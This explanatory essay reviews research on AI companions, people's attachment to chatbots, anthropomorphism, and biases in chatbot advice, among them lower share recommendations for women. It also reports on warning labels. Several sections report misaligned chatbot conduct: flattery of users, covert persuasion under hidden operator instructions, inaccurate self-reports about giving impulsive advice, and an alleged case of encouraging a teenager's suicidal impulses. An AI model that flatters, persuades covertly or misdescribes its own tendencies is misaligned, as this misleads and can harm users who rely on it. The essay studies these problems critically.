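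The trial also provides little evidence that companions are unusually habit-forming. In a follow-up survey four weeks after it ended, 22% of respondents said they had kept using Replika, compared with 62% for the word games. But the researchers had told the Replika users to use a companion, and people who seek one out may find it much harder to stop.

### Changing the description and nothing else

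Neither trial can isolate the effect of a user's beliefs, because the chatbot's behaviour may have shaped those beliefs in both. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, changed only what people heard about language models. They randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch either no video or a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions.

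Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities. Those who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Their ratings were higher for thinking (5.00 against 4.47) and emotion (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily capacities such as feeling tired. Even they mostly doubted that language models have emotions. They also trusted the output less than people who had watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77), so calling something a companion does not necessarily make it seem more reliable.

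Nine months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight hard factual questions with suggestions from an invented system called Theta. Half of the suggestions were wrong, and some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. The companion video again raised people's estimates of AI's mental capacities, but it did not significantly affect how often they gave the same answer as Theta. The rate was 77% after the companion video and 74–76% in the other groups.

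Everyone agreed with Theta less when its explanation contradicted itself, but the video describing language models as machines did make that drop larger. People who watched it agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with an average of 62% across all the groups. Describing a system as a machine may therefore make people read its answers more critically, which gives some support to critics of describing AI in human terms.

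But the change in people's beliefs about the system mostly didn't affect what they did with its answers. This may not hold for companionship. A trivia question gives people no reason to care whether Theta has intentions, but someone deciding whether to confide in a chatbot or call a friend might care a great deal. The experiment also measured effects immediately after one short video, while an app can present itself as a friend every day.

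### Attachment and addiction as psychologists define them

De Freitas argues that users of companions show all four established signs of attachment. They try to stay close to the companion, feel distress when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and use it as a secure base from which to face the rest of life. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a more cautious review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. They examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and found that the studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

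The disagreement is partly about how much evidence the word "attachment" requires. De Freitas's evidence for the different signs of attachment comes from separate studies of different people. For closeness, he cites interviews with 14 Replika users and a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. For the secure base, he cites a six-week trial in which students who used a wellness companion felt more connected to their university, and a survey in which 18% of teenagers practised social skills with companions. He acknowledges that the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative. Practising a conversation is also quite different from relying on a relationship for the confidence to live one's life. Liking a companion, talking to it often and missing it are consistent with attachment but do not establish it.

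The review was not exhaustive, two of its 12 studies had not been peer reviewed, and the records of the original search were lost, so the researchers had to go back and check each included study. The 12 studies did not prove attachment, but better studies might find it.

Claims of addiction need even stricter evidence. Problematic use involves losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out other things, or continuing despite real harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not a disorder by itself. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. Researchers have written their own questionnaires, which can produce alarming figures. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a study in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence.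 Without an agreed threshold, it is unclear how many of them had a problem.

The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes a test that fits the effects-based view better than either label does. A bond with an AI can support someone's life, and concern should begin when the person repeatedly cannot adapt when it changes, and suffers as a result. By that standard, the widower's attachment is harmless as long as he can miss an evening without distress. The editorial presents this as a proposal for research, not an established syndrome.

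### Three causes that surveys run together

If a survey finds that people who use AI companions are lonelier than people who don't, there are at least three possible explanations. The companion may have behaved in a way that drew users away from other people. Users may have believed the companion was someone, and so felt less need for anyone else. Or they may have turned to it because they were already lonely. All three could be true of the same person, and researchers couldn't distinguish them with a single survey.

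*Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive* cites a study of Danish high school students in which those who had friend-like conversations with chatbots were lonelier than non-users. As with the finding in Gallup's survey, it is unclear whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. Random assignment does not always settle this question. Guingrich and Graziano describe an earlier trial in which Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent longer talking to it were lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum, so loneliness may have led some of them to talk longer.

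Each possible cause needs a different comparison.

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it | Closest study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's behaviour | Give people, at random, versions that behave differently | Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking raised attachment and the wish for more, with no effect on psychosocial health |
| The user's belief about the system | Give the same system to everyone and, at random, describe it differently | Chen and colleagues | The companion description changed beliefs but not overall reliance on factual answers |
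| The user's prior loneliness | Measure loneliness first, then randomly assign lonely and less lonely people to a companion or another activity | Guingrich and Graziano | Vulnerable users did not report larger social effects, but the groups were small |

In the last of these studies, the researchers divided the Replika group into 31 more vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people, based on loneliness, self-esteem, mental health and similar measures. With groups this small, the comparison could easily miss a real difference. It also combined loneliness with other difficulties, so it is only a rough test of the effect of loneliness.

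The other two results don't settle why people grow attached. Kirk and colleagues changed the system's behaviour, but people's beliefs changed too, so participants may have grown more attached because the chatbot was pleasant to talk to or because it came to seem more like a conscious being. To find out, researchers could give people either a friendly or a plain chatbot, and describe it to half of each group as a companion and to the other half as a machine. If friendliness increased attachment equally under both descriptions, belief would probably matter little. If it did so only when people thought of the chatbot as a companion, belief would matter a great deal.

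Current evidence points more to the system's behaviour than to users' beliefs about it as the cause of attachment. This would help explain why the heavy users Manoli and colleagues interviewed were deeply attached to chatbots while denying that the chatbots had real human qualities. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) also looks for the sources of harm in the systems themselves. If behaviour is the main cause, reminding users that a companion is only software may do little to weaken their attachment, because it never depended on believing otherwise.

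### Deaths and lawsuits

Families have sued chatbot companies over deaths, a far graver harm than any the trials measured. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) discusses a wrongful-death suit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had used Character.AI. The commentary states as fact that his chatbot encouraged him to act on suicidal impulses. In a lawsuit, such a claim is an allegation until a court rules on it, and the court would also have to decide whether the chatbot's messages caused the death. A settlement can end a case without deciding either question.

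In October 2025, Character.AI announced restrictions on users under 18, including a limit of two hours a day and an end to open-ended chats. Psychiatric Times describes the company as admitting that its companions can cause harm, but a general admission does not show what happened in any particular case. Some young users reacted with panic and grief, and wrote that they were losing the only "person" who listened. Abruptly withdrawing a companion may therefore harm the users who depend on it most, even if it protects others.

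The three possible causes are especially hard to separate in a single death. A record of the conversations can show how the system behaved and may show what the user believed about it, but not what would have happened without the chatbot, because the user may have turned to it because they were already in despair. Even then, the system can make the crisis worse, and the user's vulnerability may be a reason to expect more care from the company that made the chatbot.

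Reassuring averages from trials do little to rule out rare, serious harm. In the British trial, participants could press a button to report harm, and they used it only for technical problems. When researchers see no cases of an event among $n$ people, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at about $3/n$. For the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation in the month-long trial, that is about 1 in 670. The trial could therefore have missed serious harm that would affect about 1,500 of every million users. Its participants were also adults who had short conversations under supervision, while the boy in the lawsuit was 14.

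## What is missed when an AI adviser is treated as neutral?

People who ask a chatbot for advice see only the answers to their own questions. If it tells most people to keep the peace with a difficult colleague, or recommends fewer shares to women than to men, a user can't see the pattern from a single conversation. Someone who thinks of the system as neutral also has no reason to look for one. Researchers can find such patterns by putting the same questions to a system many times and counting its recommendations.

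### From questionnaires to requests for advice

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, did this for everyday dilemmas. The team, mostly from Google, calls its method STAR. It has five steps:

1. The researchers collected 260 statements from psychological questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness.
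2. They turned 155 of these into general advice. For example, a statement about trying to see things from the side of someone who has upset you became a recommendation that people should do so. They dropped statements that no adviser could recommend, such as one about sweating when anxious.
3. Gemini 3 wrote 16 short requests for advice from each recommendation. Each request described two possible actions, one that followed the recommendation and one that went against it. Three people checked every scenario, and the researchers kept those that all three accepted.
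4. Ten people chose the action they preferred in each scenario. They came from a pool of 550, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom.
5. Each of 25 models answered every scenario 20 times in its own words, and another model matched each answer to one of the two actions.

The 23,000 scenarios mentioned in the paper's abstract are probably human judgements. There were 155 recommendations with 16 scenarios each, or 2,480 scenarios, of which 2,262 passed the check. Ten people judged each of these, which makes about 23,000 judgements.

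The researchers told the models to recommend exactly one action in no more than two sentences. Without this instruction, most models often replied that either option could work. The results therefore describe the advice people get when they insist on a clear answer.

### Advice that most people would not give

In some scenarios, at least eight of the ten people preferred the same action. When all ten agreed, the most capable models nearly always recommended that action. When eight or nine agreed, these models still recommended against the majority's choice in 15–20% of scenarios. Smaller models often did little better than chance.

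In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the human judges preferred waiting, but Grok 4 recommended booking. In another, a manager is as frightened of layoffs as the team is, and asks whether to admit it. 90% of the judges preferred hiding the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it. Grok's advice is plainly poor, but Claude's is defensible, so going against a majority is not always a mistake.

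Ten people are also a small sample. If the public were evenly split on a dilemma, at least eight of the ten would still choose the same side about 11% of the time. So in some of the scenarios that count against the models, there may have been no real consensus.

In a summary for general readers with the same title, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) describe some patterns in these disagreements. Models tended to encourage emotional openness at work where people preferred composure, and to favour harmony in disputes where people would have held to their position. A user who knew this could allow for it, as they would with advice from a friend who hates arguments.

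### One answer where people are divided

The models' advice was much more uniform than people's preferences. Taubenfeld and colleagues measured agreement as the share of answers on the more popular side, so it runs from 50% to 100%. The table shows the scenarios in which people split about evenly. A few coin tosses rarely split exactly in half, so the fair comparison is with the average agreement coin tosses would produce.

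| Answers compared | Agreement expected from coin tosses | Agreement found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 answers from one model | 59% | Over 91% on average |
| One answer from each of ten different models | 62% | Over 83% |

The second row shows that a second opinion from another chatbot may add little. If three assistants each independently take the popular side 83% of the time, all three will agree in about 58% of cases, compared with 25% for three coin tosses.

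Two models can agree on most dilemmas and still lean in different directions on the rest. Taubenfeld and colleagues report in their summary that leading models differed in how often they favoured the more empathetic or assertive option in divided cases.

Part of the agreement may come from the order in which each scenario mentions its two actions, which Taubenfeld and colleagues do not report reversing. Models that all tended to choose the action mentioned last would agree with themselves and with each other for that reason alone. Tendencies to favor an option because of its position are common. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave 59 model versions choices in which any option was acceptable, and the models chose the first option more often than expected in 265 of 711 comparisons. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that an option's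 position affected investment choices mostly when the two options were close in value. Dilemmas that divide people evenly may well be close in this sense, so such a tendency would affect them most.

The study also adds to the evidence that models' self-reports are unreliable. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but in scenarios where people disagreed about what to do, most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. A user who asked one of these models whether it gave impulsive advice would probably have received false reassurance.

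### A million people with the same dilemma

Suppose a million people ask the same chatbot about a dilemma that divides people evenly, and they all insist on an answer. If the chatbot gives the same answer 91% of the time, about 910,000 of them would hear that answer and 90,000 would hear the other. If each had asked a friend instead, about 500,000 would have heard each answer.

The effect on what people do would be smaller, because many would ignore the advice. Suppose half of them already favoured each option, and a quarter of those advised to choose the other one changed their minds. About 114,000 would switch to the popular option and 11,000 away from it, so an even split would become roughly 60 to 40. Real users would also describe their situations differently, so the advice could vary more than it did in a test with identical wording.

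Whether this would be harmful is less clear. Taubenfeld and colleagues do not claim that an assistant's advice should mirror the spread of human opinion. A chatbot could match that spread by choosing its answers at random, which would help nobody. Users also have good reason to want the same answer when they ask the same question twice.

The effect of uniform advice depends on why people disagree. If the two options are about equally good, a million people lose little by choosing the same one. If the better option depends on something the question left out, such as how the manager's team handles bad news, uniform advice will be wrong for many people. And if people disagree because they value different things, the chatbot's usual answer will favour one set of values that users never chose. Mistakes also accumulate when advice is uniform, because a flaw in one model could mislead most of its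 users in the same direction, while friends who give bad advice are wrong in different ways.

### Six models at a poker table

STAR measured four traits through advice about everyday life. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for a stable attitude to risk in how six models played no-limit Texas Hold'em poker. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro. In this game, players bet on two private cards before seeing any of the shared ones. At each turn, a model could fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise (increase the bet).

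Rong and colleagues had each model play 30 blocks of 100 poker hands against copies of itself. They recorded how often it chose to put chips in before the first shared cards, and how often it raised at that stage. GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands and raised in about 21%, while Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek entered 18–23% and raised in 6–15%. The models differed more from each other than each one varied from block to block. When the six models played each other, four played much the same way as before, while GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini more cautious. The researchers conclude that each model has a stable risk profile.

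However, the labels and order of the options never varied. Every prompt listed the actions as "fold, call, raise", and only the cards and seats changed. A model that tended to pick the first option would fold often and look consistently cautious, so a response bias could produce the same pattern as an attitude to risk. This bias can't explain everything, because most models entered fewer hands when the compulsory bets rose, even though the list of actions stayed the same. But Gemini, which looked the most cautious, hardly changed its play. That could come from a dislike of risk, a habit of folding, or a fixed idea of good poker.

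Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, ran the missing check with a simpler task and mostly newer models. They offered each model either a sure number of tokens or a 50% chance of 20 tokens, and found the sure amount at which it stopped preferring the gamble. A model that cares only about the average result should switch at about 10 tokens. The researchers then changed the order of the options, the answer format and the wording. Reversing the order made no difference to the switching point of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6, but it moved Claude Opus 5's by almost a whole token. (The paper's text at one point calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its numbers measure variation, so they show the opposite.)

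These results support the idea that some current models handle risk consistently, at least in simple bets. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using three other kinds of task, though Grok 4's decisions varied more than those of most other models. But most of the newest models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested were close to risk-neutral, meaning they chose by average payoff, so GPT and Gemini differed much less in the bets than they had at poker. This may be because the model versions were different, or because the tasks were, since a model's style of playing poker may not reflect a general attitude to risk.

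Risk neutrality is also a leaning. Suppose a saver can choose between £90,000 for certain and a 50% chance of £200,000. The gamble is worth £100,000 on average, so a risk-neutral adviser would recommend it, but most people with only one set of savings would be wise to refuse.

An operator's instructions can also change a model's attitude to risk. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B choose among nine numbered locations where rewards and danger rose together. Its choices averaged 4.3 with no persona, 3.1 with a short description of someone who avoids risk, and 7.2 with a description of someone who seeks it. In the earlier card experiments, telling models to be disciplined had little reliable effect, perhaps because those instructions described a general trait, while these described an attitude to risk itself. Users may therefore learn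 little about a product from a published risk profile if the product uses different instructions.

### Which values guide medical advice

Doctors often face choices with no single correct answer, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models and 25 physicians 50 such dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options in random order. The physicians disagreed a great deal, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option got more than 70% of their votes. But when asked about each case ten times, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of cases.

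Chandak and colleagues then worked out which values these choices served. They used four from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness between the patient and others). They fitted the equation

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_v w_v\,\Delta_v$$

Here $p$ is the share of a model's answers that chose the first option. For each value $v$, $\Delta_v$ measures, on a scale from −2 to 2, how much more the first option favours that value than the second. The weight $w_v$ measures how strongly the value influences the model's choices. A model that repeatedly overrides patients' wishes to prevent harm gets a low weight for autonomy and a high one for nonmaleficence. The researchers converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

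Autonomy had a share of 44% for the physicians as a group, but between 6% and 13% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The exact shares are uncertain, because physicians often disagreed about which values an option served. When the researchers used a second set of physicians' labels, the ranking of all four values stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models. The set of models that differed most from the physicians changed much less.

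In this study, unlike in STAR, neither the order of the options nor an instruction to choose could have produced the consistency. When the researchers removed that instruction, about 99% of replies still recommended one option, though the cases were written to make it difficult to put off a decision. Models also discussed the values on both sides before choosing, so a patient could read a balanced explanation without suspecting that the recommendation was almost always the same.

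The 12 models differed about as much as the physicians did, so a second opinion from another model may be more useful here than in STAR's everyday dilemmas. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI more than 300,000 questions that set one value against another, and also found distinct priorities among the models.

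Chandak and colleagues' study included no patients, so it can't show how such leanings affect treatment. The nearest evidence is about ordinary health advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes and afterwards reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a record of what people did.

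### Investment advice and what savers did with it

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 US adults to write the questions they would ask a chatbot about saving and investing. The researchers sent these questions to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed its advice every year of their lives. Much of the advice was sound and would have led nearly everyone to build up savings and invest in diversified share funds, with a smaller proportion in shares after age 45. But it also had some odd leanings, such as recommending sharp spending cuts after a job loss even to people with enough savings to avoid them.

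GPT-5.2 also recommended putting a smaller proportion in shares when the questions came from women. To find out why, the researchers took questions that didn't reveal the writer's sex and added a label such as "I am a man". About two-thirds of the difference came from what men and women had written. The other third came from the label alone, as GPT-5.2 recommended more in shares when the same question appeared to come from a man. Labels for race made essentially no difference. The main results were similar for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra.

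In the simulation, people who used men's questions had about 5% more wealth at 60 than people who used women's. The label can account for only part of this difference. Still, a woman who received this advice would see a sensible recommendation in a measured tone, and could not tell that a man with the same question would have received a different one.

The simulation assumed that people follow the advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 employees in South Korea. Participants divided an imaginary pension among 11 investment products and received a bonus that depended on how their choices performed. They then saw an AI recommendation and could change their choices. Half, chosen at random, saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, and the rest saw a more conservative one from GPT-4o. Both models had received the same information about the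 products.

After seeing the recommendation, 81% of participants changed their portfolios. Of these, 95% moved towards the recommendation, typically about halfway. On a scale from the conservative recommendation (0) to the aggressive one (1), the two groups' final portfolios were 0.37 apart on average, so the gap between the groups was about 37% of the gap between the recommendations. If one recommendation put 40 percentage points more into risky funds than the other, the two groups would end up about 15 points apart.

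The aggressive advice led people to take more risk for a higher expected return, with no detectable improvement in the return per unit of risk. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference. Participants knew the advice came from an AI, but not which one, so their retirement plans depended partly on a leaning they could not see. The advice came from spring 2024 models, and current ones may lean differently. Participants had also made their own choice before seeing the advice, which may have anchored them, so someone who asks a chatbot before forming a view might follow it more closely.

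### When moral advice changes people's judgement

A chatbot's leaning can also disappear once a conversation begins. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and said how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. When the researchers asked the model directly, it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, it suggested a figure 64% of the time, and the average was £37, compared with £36 for human advisers.

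Average donations were £26 after talking to ChatGPT, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice. These differences were not statistically significant, though with 572 participants, a difference of a few pounds could have gone undetected. Participants rated the AI's advice as more convincing than the human advice, but it did not lead to larger donations.

In most of the conversations, ChatGPT sided with the user despite its leaning towards generosity. It affirmed users' plans in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. STAR and similar tests may miss this because the model gives a single recommendation and the user never replies. A model that reliably recommends confronting a colleague may stop recommending it when the user sounds reluctant.

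Other experiments found that a model can change people's moral judgements if it sticks to a position. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o one of two sets of instructions. One version argued that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and the other that the best act is the one with the best results. In the first of two experiments, 124 people each discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one version. Each group's judgements moved towards its chatbot's view. The groups differed by 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations straight afterwards, and by 0.5 to 0.7 two weeks later. Participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers, but the second experiment also found effects on opinions about public policy. The researchers created these leanings on purpose, and an operator could do the same with instructions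 that users never see.

A chatbot may influence users even when it recommends nothing. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 US adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to help them think without recommending an action. Others read a fixed AI-written list of things to consider. Those who had a conversation then gave more weight to personal interests and less to obligations towards others, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The effect had almost gone by the next task, and the advice that participants wrote did not become more alike, so the effect's practical importance is doubtful. But participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict whose priorities had shifted, which suggests that users can't judge a chatbot's influence from their impression of it.

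The experiments on pensions, donations and moral dilemmas differ in many ways, but their results are consistent. Choi and colleagues showed people fixed recommendations, Lyu and colleagues told the model to hold a position, and in both cases people moved towards the advice. When Maier and colleagues let the model adapt to the user, donations did not detectably change. A leaning that a model shows when tested on single questions may therefore matter most when a product gives its recommendation once, or keeps to it when the user objects.

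### A leaning does not need a trait behind it

Many of these leanings would be hard to describe with a personality word. GPT-5.4 looked bold in poker, GPT-5.6 was close to risk-neutral in simple bets, and GPT-5.2 told people to build up savings and cut their spending after losing a job. These are different versions of GPT, but a user told that GPT was "bold" or "cautious" would still learn little about its advice on pensions. In medicine, a model can defer to patients in one kind of case and overrule them in another.

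Narrow leanings like these can have large effects even if the system has no broader trait. If a system recommends somewhat fewer shares to women, that advice affects them whether or not the system is also cautious about rashes or disputes with a landlord. The cost depends on how many women ask for investment advice, how many follow it and how much money is involved.

Believing that a chatbot has a broad trait can hide a bias in its advice. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot is careful may see its recommendation to put little money in shares as more evidence of care rather than a sign of bias.

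## What developers, organisations and lawmakers can do

Suppose a bank discovers that its chatbot recommends fewer shares to women than to men. It could correct the model, publish what it found, or remind customers that they are talking to a machine. The reminder would not help the women, who already knew it was a machine and had no way to see the pattern. Such reminders are meant for people who expect software to have a person's loyalty or judgement. Lawmakers have nevertheless relied heavily on them, and trials from 2026 suggest that reminders achieve little.

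### Fewer humanlike cues

Critics who worry that people read too much personality into AI would start with the product's design. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 overview of risks and remedies, advises developers to leave out humanlike cues whose social effect goes beyond what the product needs. A customer service bot may benefit from a name and a friendly tone, but the same cues carry more risk in medicine, therapy or companionship, where people may rely on the system more. Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* recommends making all chatbots less humanlike by default.

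Developers can't easily tell which humanlike cues to remove. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes, then asked what had made it seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% its grasp of their point of view and 23% its speed. Almost nobody mentioned consciousness. Developers can easily delete a name or a portrait, but they can't remove good conversation without making the product worse.

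In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, the researchers compared a plain, factual chatbot with one that had a human name, an informal style and a warm manner. People rated the warmer chatbot 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale. But the warmer design did not raise trust everywhere, and design choices that increased trust or engagement in one country could reduce them in another. The researchers did this work at Google, which sells a chatbot, and the conversations were short and avoided sensitive subjects. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that one rule about names and emojis would protect everybody.

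Removing emotional language may not reduce reliance either. The overview cites a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice. Those who credited it with more feeling were slightly less likely to. The study can't show that these beliefs caused the difference. But people could become less attached to a chatbot that never mentions feelings and still trust it when it recommends the wrong dose of a medicine.

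A colder manner has drawbacks too. People may take criticism better from a warm adviser, and coldness at the wrong moment can hurt. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of harms in AI companionship, includes a user's complaint to a chatbot that "my wife is cheating on me, and you're asking for my name".

### Reminders and warnings

Reminders are easy to add and leave the rest of the product unchanged. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested one on 1,500 UK adults in July 2026. Each person chatted with GPT-5.6 Terra, which was instructed to argue for a government policy and hide that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner during it. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its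 method and the order to conceal its aim.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label probably failed because it told people what they already knew. In every group, including the one without a label, 98–99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. The instructions gave people new information and halved the chatbot's persuasive effect. The researchers had picked issues on which chatbots persuade well, so the shifts in opinion would be smaller on many subjects. People might also stop noticing such a card once they had seen it often.

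In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested labels on personal advice from a chatbot. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. One group saw no banner, and a second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", which had no detectable effect. A third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning plus a statement that this harms relationships and well-being.

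Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity, by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw a warning were about as sure they were in the right, and about as willing to make amends, as people who saw none. The warnings may have helped slightly, since the results are compatible with a drop in certainty of up to 0.2 standard deviations. People who saw a warning also felt just as understood, which may explain how flattery can work even on people who trust the chatbot less. A company could therefore point to a warning that users had read and believed, even though its chatbot still influenced them nearly as much.

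It is unclear why a card of instructions halved persuasion when a warning about flattery did little. One difference is that the card identified exactly which claims to discount, whereas people warned that a chatbot "may agree with you" must work out whether it is doing so now. People may also find it easier to resist an argument about policy than a verdict in their own favour. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by showing users the flattering chatbot's instructions.

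Even disclosing a chatbot's instructions in full can't reveal a leaning that nobody intended. The bank never told its chatbot to recommend fewer shares to women, so that leaning would not appear on a card quoting those instructions.

Reminders might also do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Reminding them of this could encourage them to confide more, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. A reminder could also make an isolated person lonelier, and the researchers fear that in extreme cases it could add to suicidal thoughts. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* described being sad about "venting to an AI because it feels like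 I have no one else". The argument draws on related research, and no trial has measured how often reminders hurt lonely users. But reminders have so little benefit that even a modest risk matters, and the two researchers want studies of when to send them and when to pause them.

### Plainer words and better-informed users

The overview recommends that companies write that a system "processes" a question rather than "understands" it, and call software that pursues goals an "agentic tool". How much such wording makes a system seem human depends on the context. In an experiment by Park and colleagues, which the overview cites, expressions of empathy made a chatbot seem more human when it was openly a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. In another, a system that called itself "I" instead of "the system" did not seem more human overall. Petersen and Almor found that describing AI as an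 agent or as an instrument also changed how people divided responsibility for harm between the AI and its creators. This supports EPIC's concern about headlines in which the chatbot is the only actor, and suggests that plain language matters in news reports, contracts and laws.

Teaching people about AI has had mixed results. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a benefit, but Puppart and Aru (2025), cited in Ibrahim and colleagues' study of warning labels, found that a short lesson did not reduce reliance on ChatGPT's wrong answers. Technical knowledge can also increase attachment. The overview describes school students who felt closer to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, and thought it more intelligent, after spending a week learning to program it. Lessons may need to directly address the assumption that a friendly AI gives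 good advice, as well as explain how the software works.

Staff need guidance too. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 30 US technology workers in late 2023. They found competing ideas of what "humanlike" meant and little guidance on its risks. Only four of the 30 worked on training models, and companies may have written better guidance since. But an instruction to "avoid unnecessary humanlike features" will achieve little if an engineer thinks it refers to the avatar and a publicist thinks it refers to the adjectives used to promote the product.

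### Publishing what a system does

People who worry about under-reading want developers to test for dispositions and publish the results. Developers already publish two kinds of document that help. A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, sets out how a company wants its models to act, and both of these include instructions not to flatter users. A system card accompanies a new model and reports the developer's tests of its abilities and risks. GPT-4o's card, for example, covered emotional reliance, after early users of its voice mode said things like "This is our last day together".

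A specification gives users a standard to hold the company to, but it describes what the company intends, and OpenAI did not intend the flattery of April 2025. A system card is better evidence because it reports what a model did, but it may not cover the product a customer uses, since the same model can behave differently with other instructions or through another interface. Developers also find only the problems they look for, so a card could report excellent results on deception and omit that the model gives men and women different investment advice.

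A failed test is harder to overrule than the vague unease OpenAI's testers felt before the April 2025 update. But a developer that sets the standard, runs the tests and judges the results can still choose to release a model that fails.

Testing costs money and can delay a product. Publishing the questions would let developers train models to pass the test, while keeping them secret would make the results harder for outsiders to check. A sensible compromise is to publish the method and some example questions, and have an independent tester keep the remaining questions secret.

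### Control over manner

If a chatbot's effect on people is what matters, its users may be the best judges of how it should talk to them. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, built a chatbot on GPT-4.1 with eight sliders for qualities such as decency, engagement, instability and subservience. Sixty people talked to it about a stressful deadline, a nightmare or a difficult team, and could move one slider with each message. Across all three subjects they wanted a decent, engaging and helpful chatbot, but adjusted other qualities to suit the task.

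Participants in this small study valued the control that the sliders gave them over the chatbot's personality. They also saw the chatbot as more humanlike and reported more trust in it. The overview describes a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Birch that apps should regularly prompt users to change a chatbot's personality, as players do with video game characters, so that they remember someone made it up. The sliders may have had the opposite effect, though the study can't establish that they were the cause because every participant had them.

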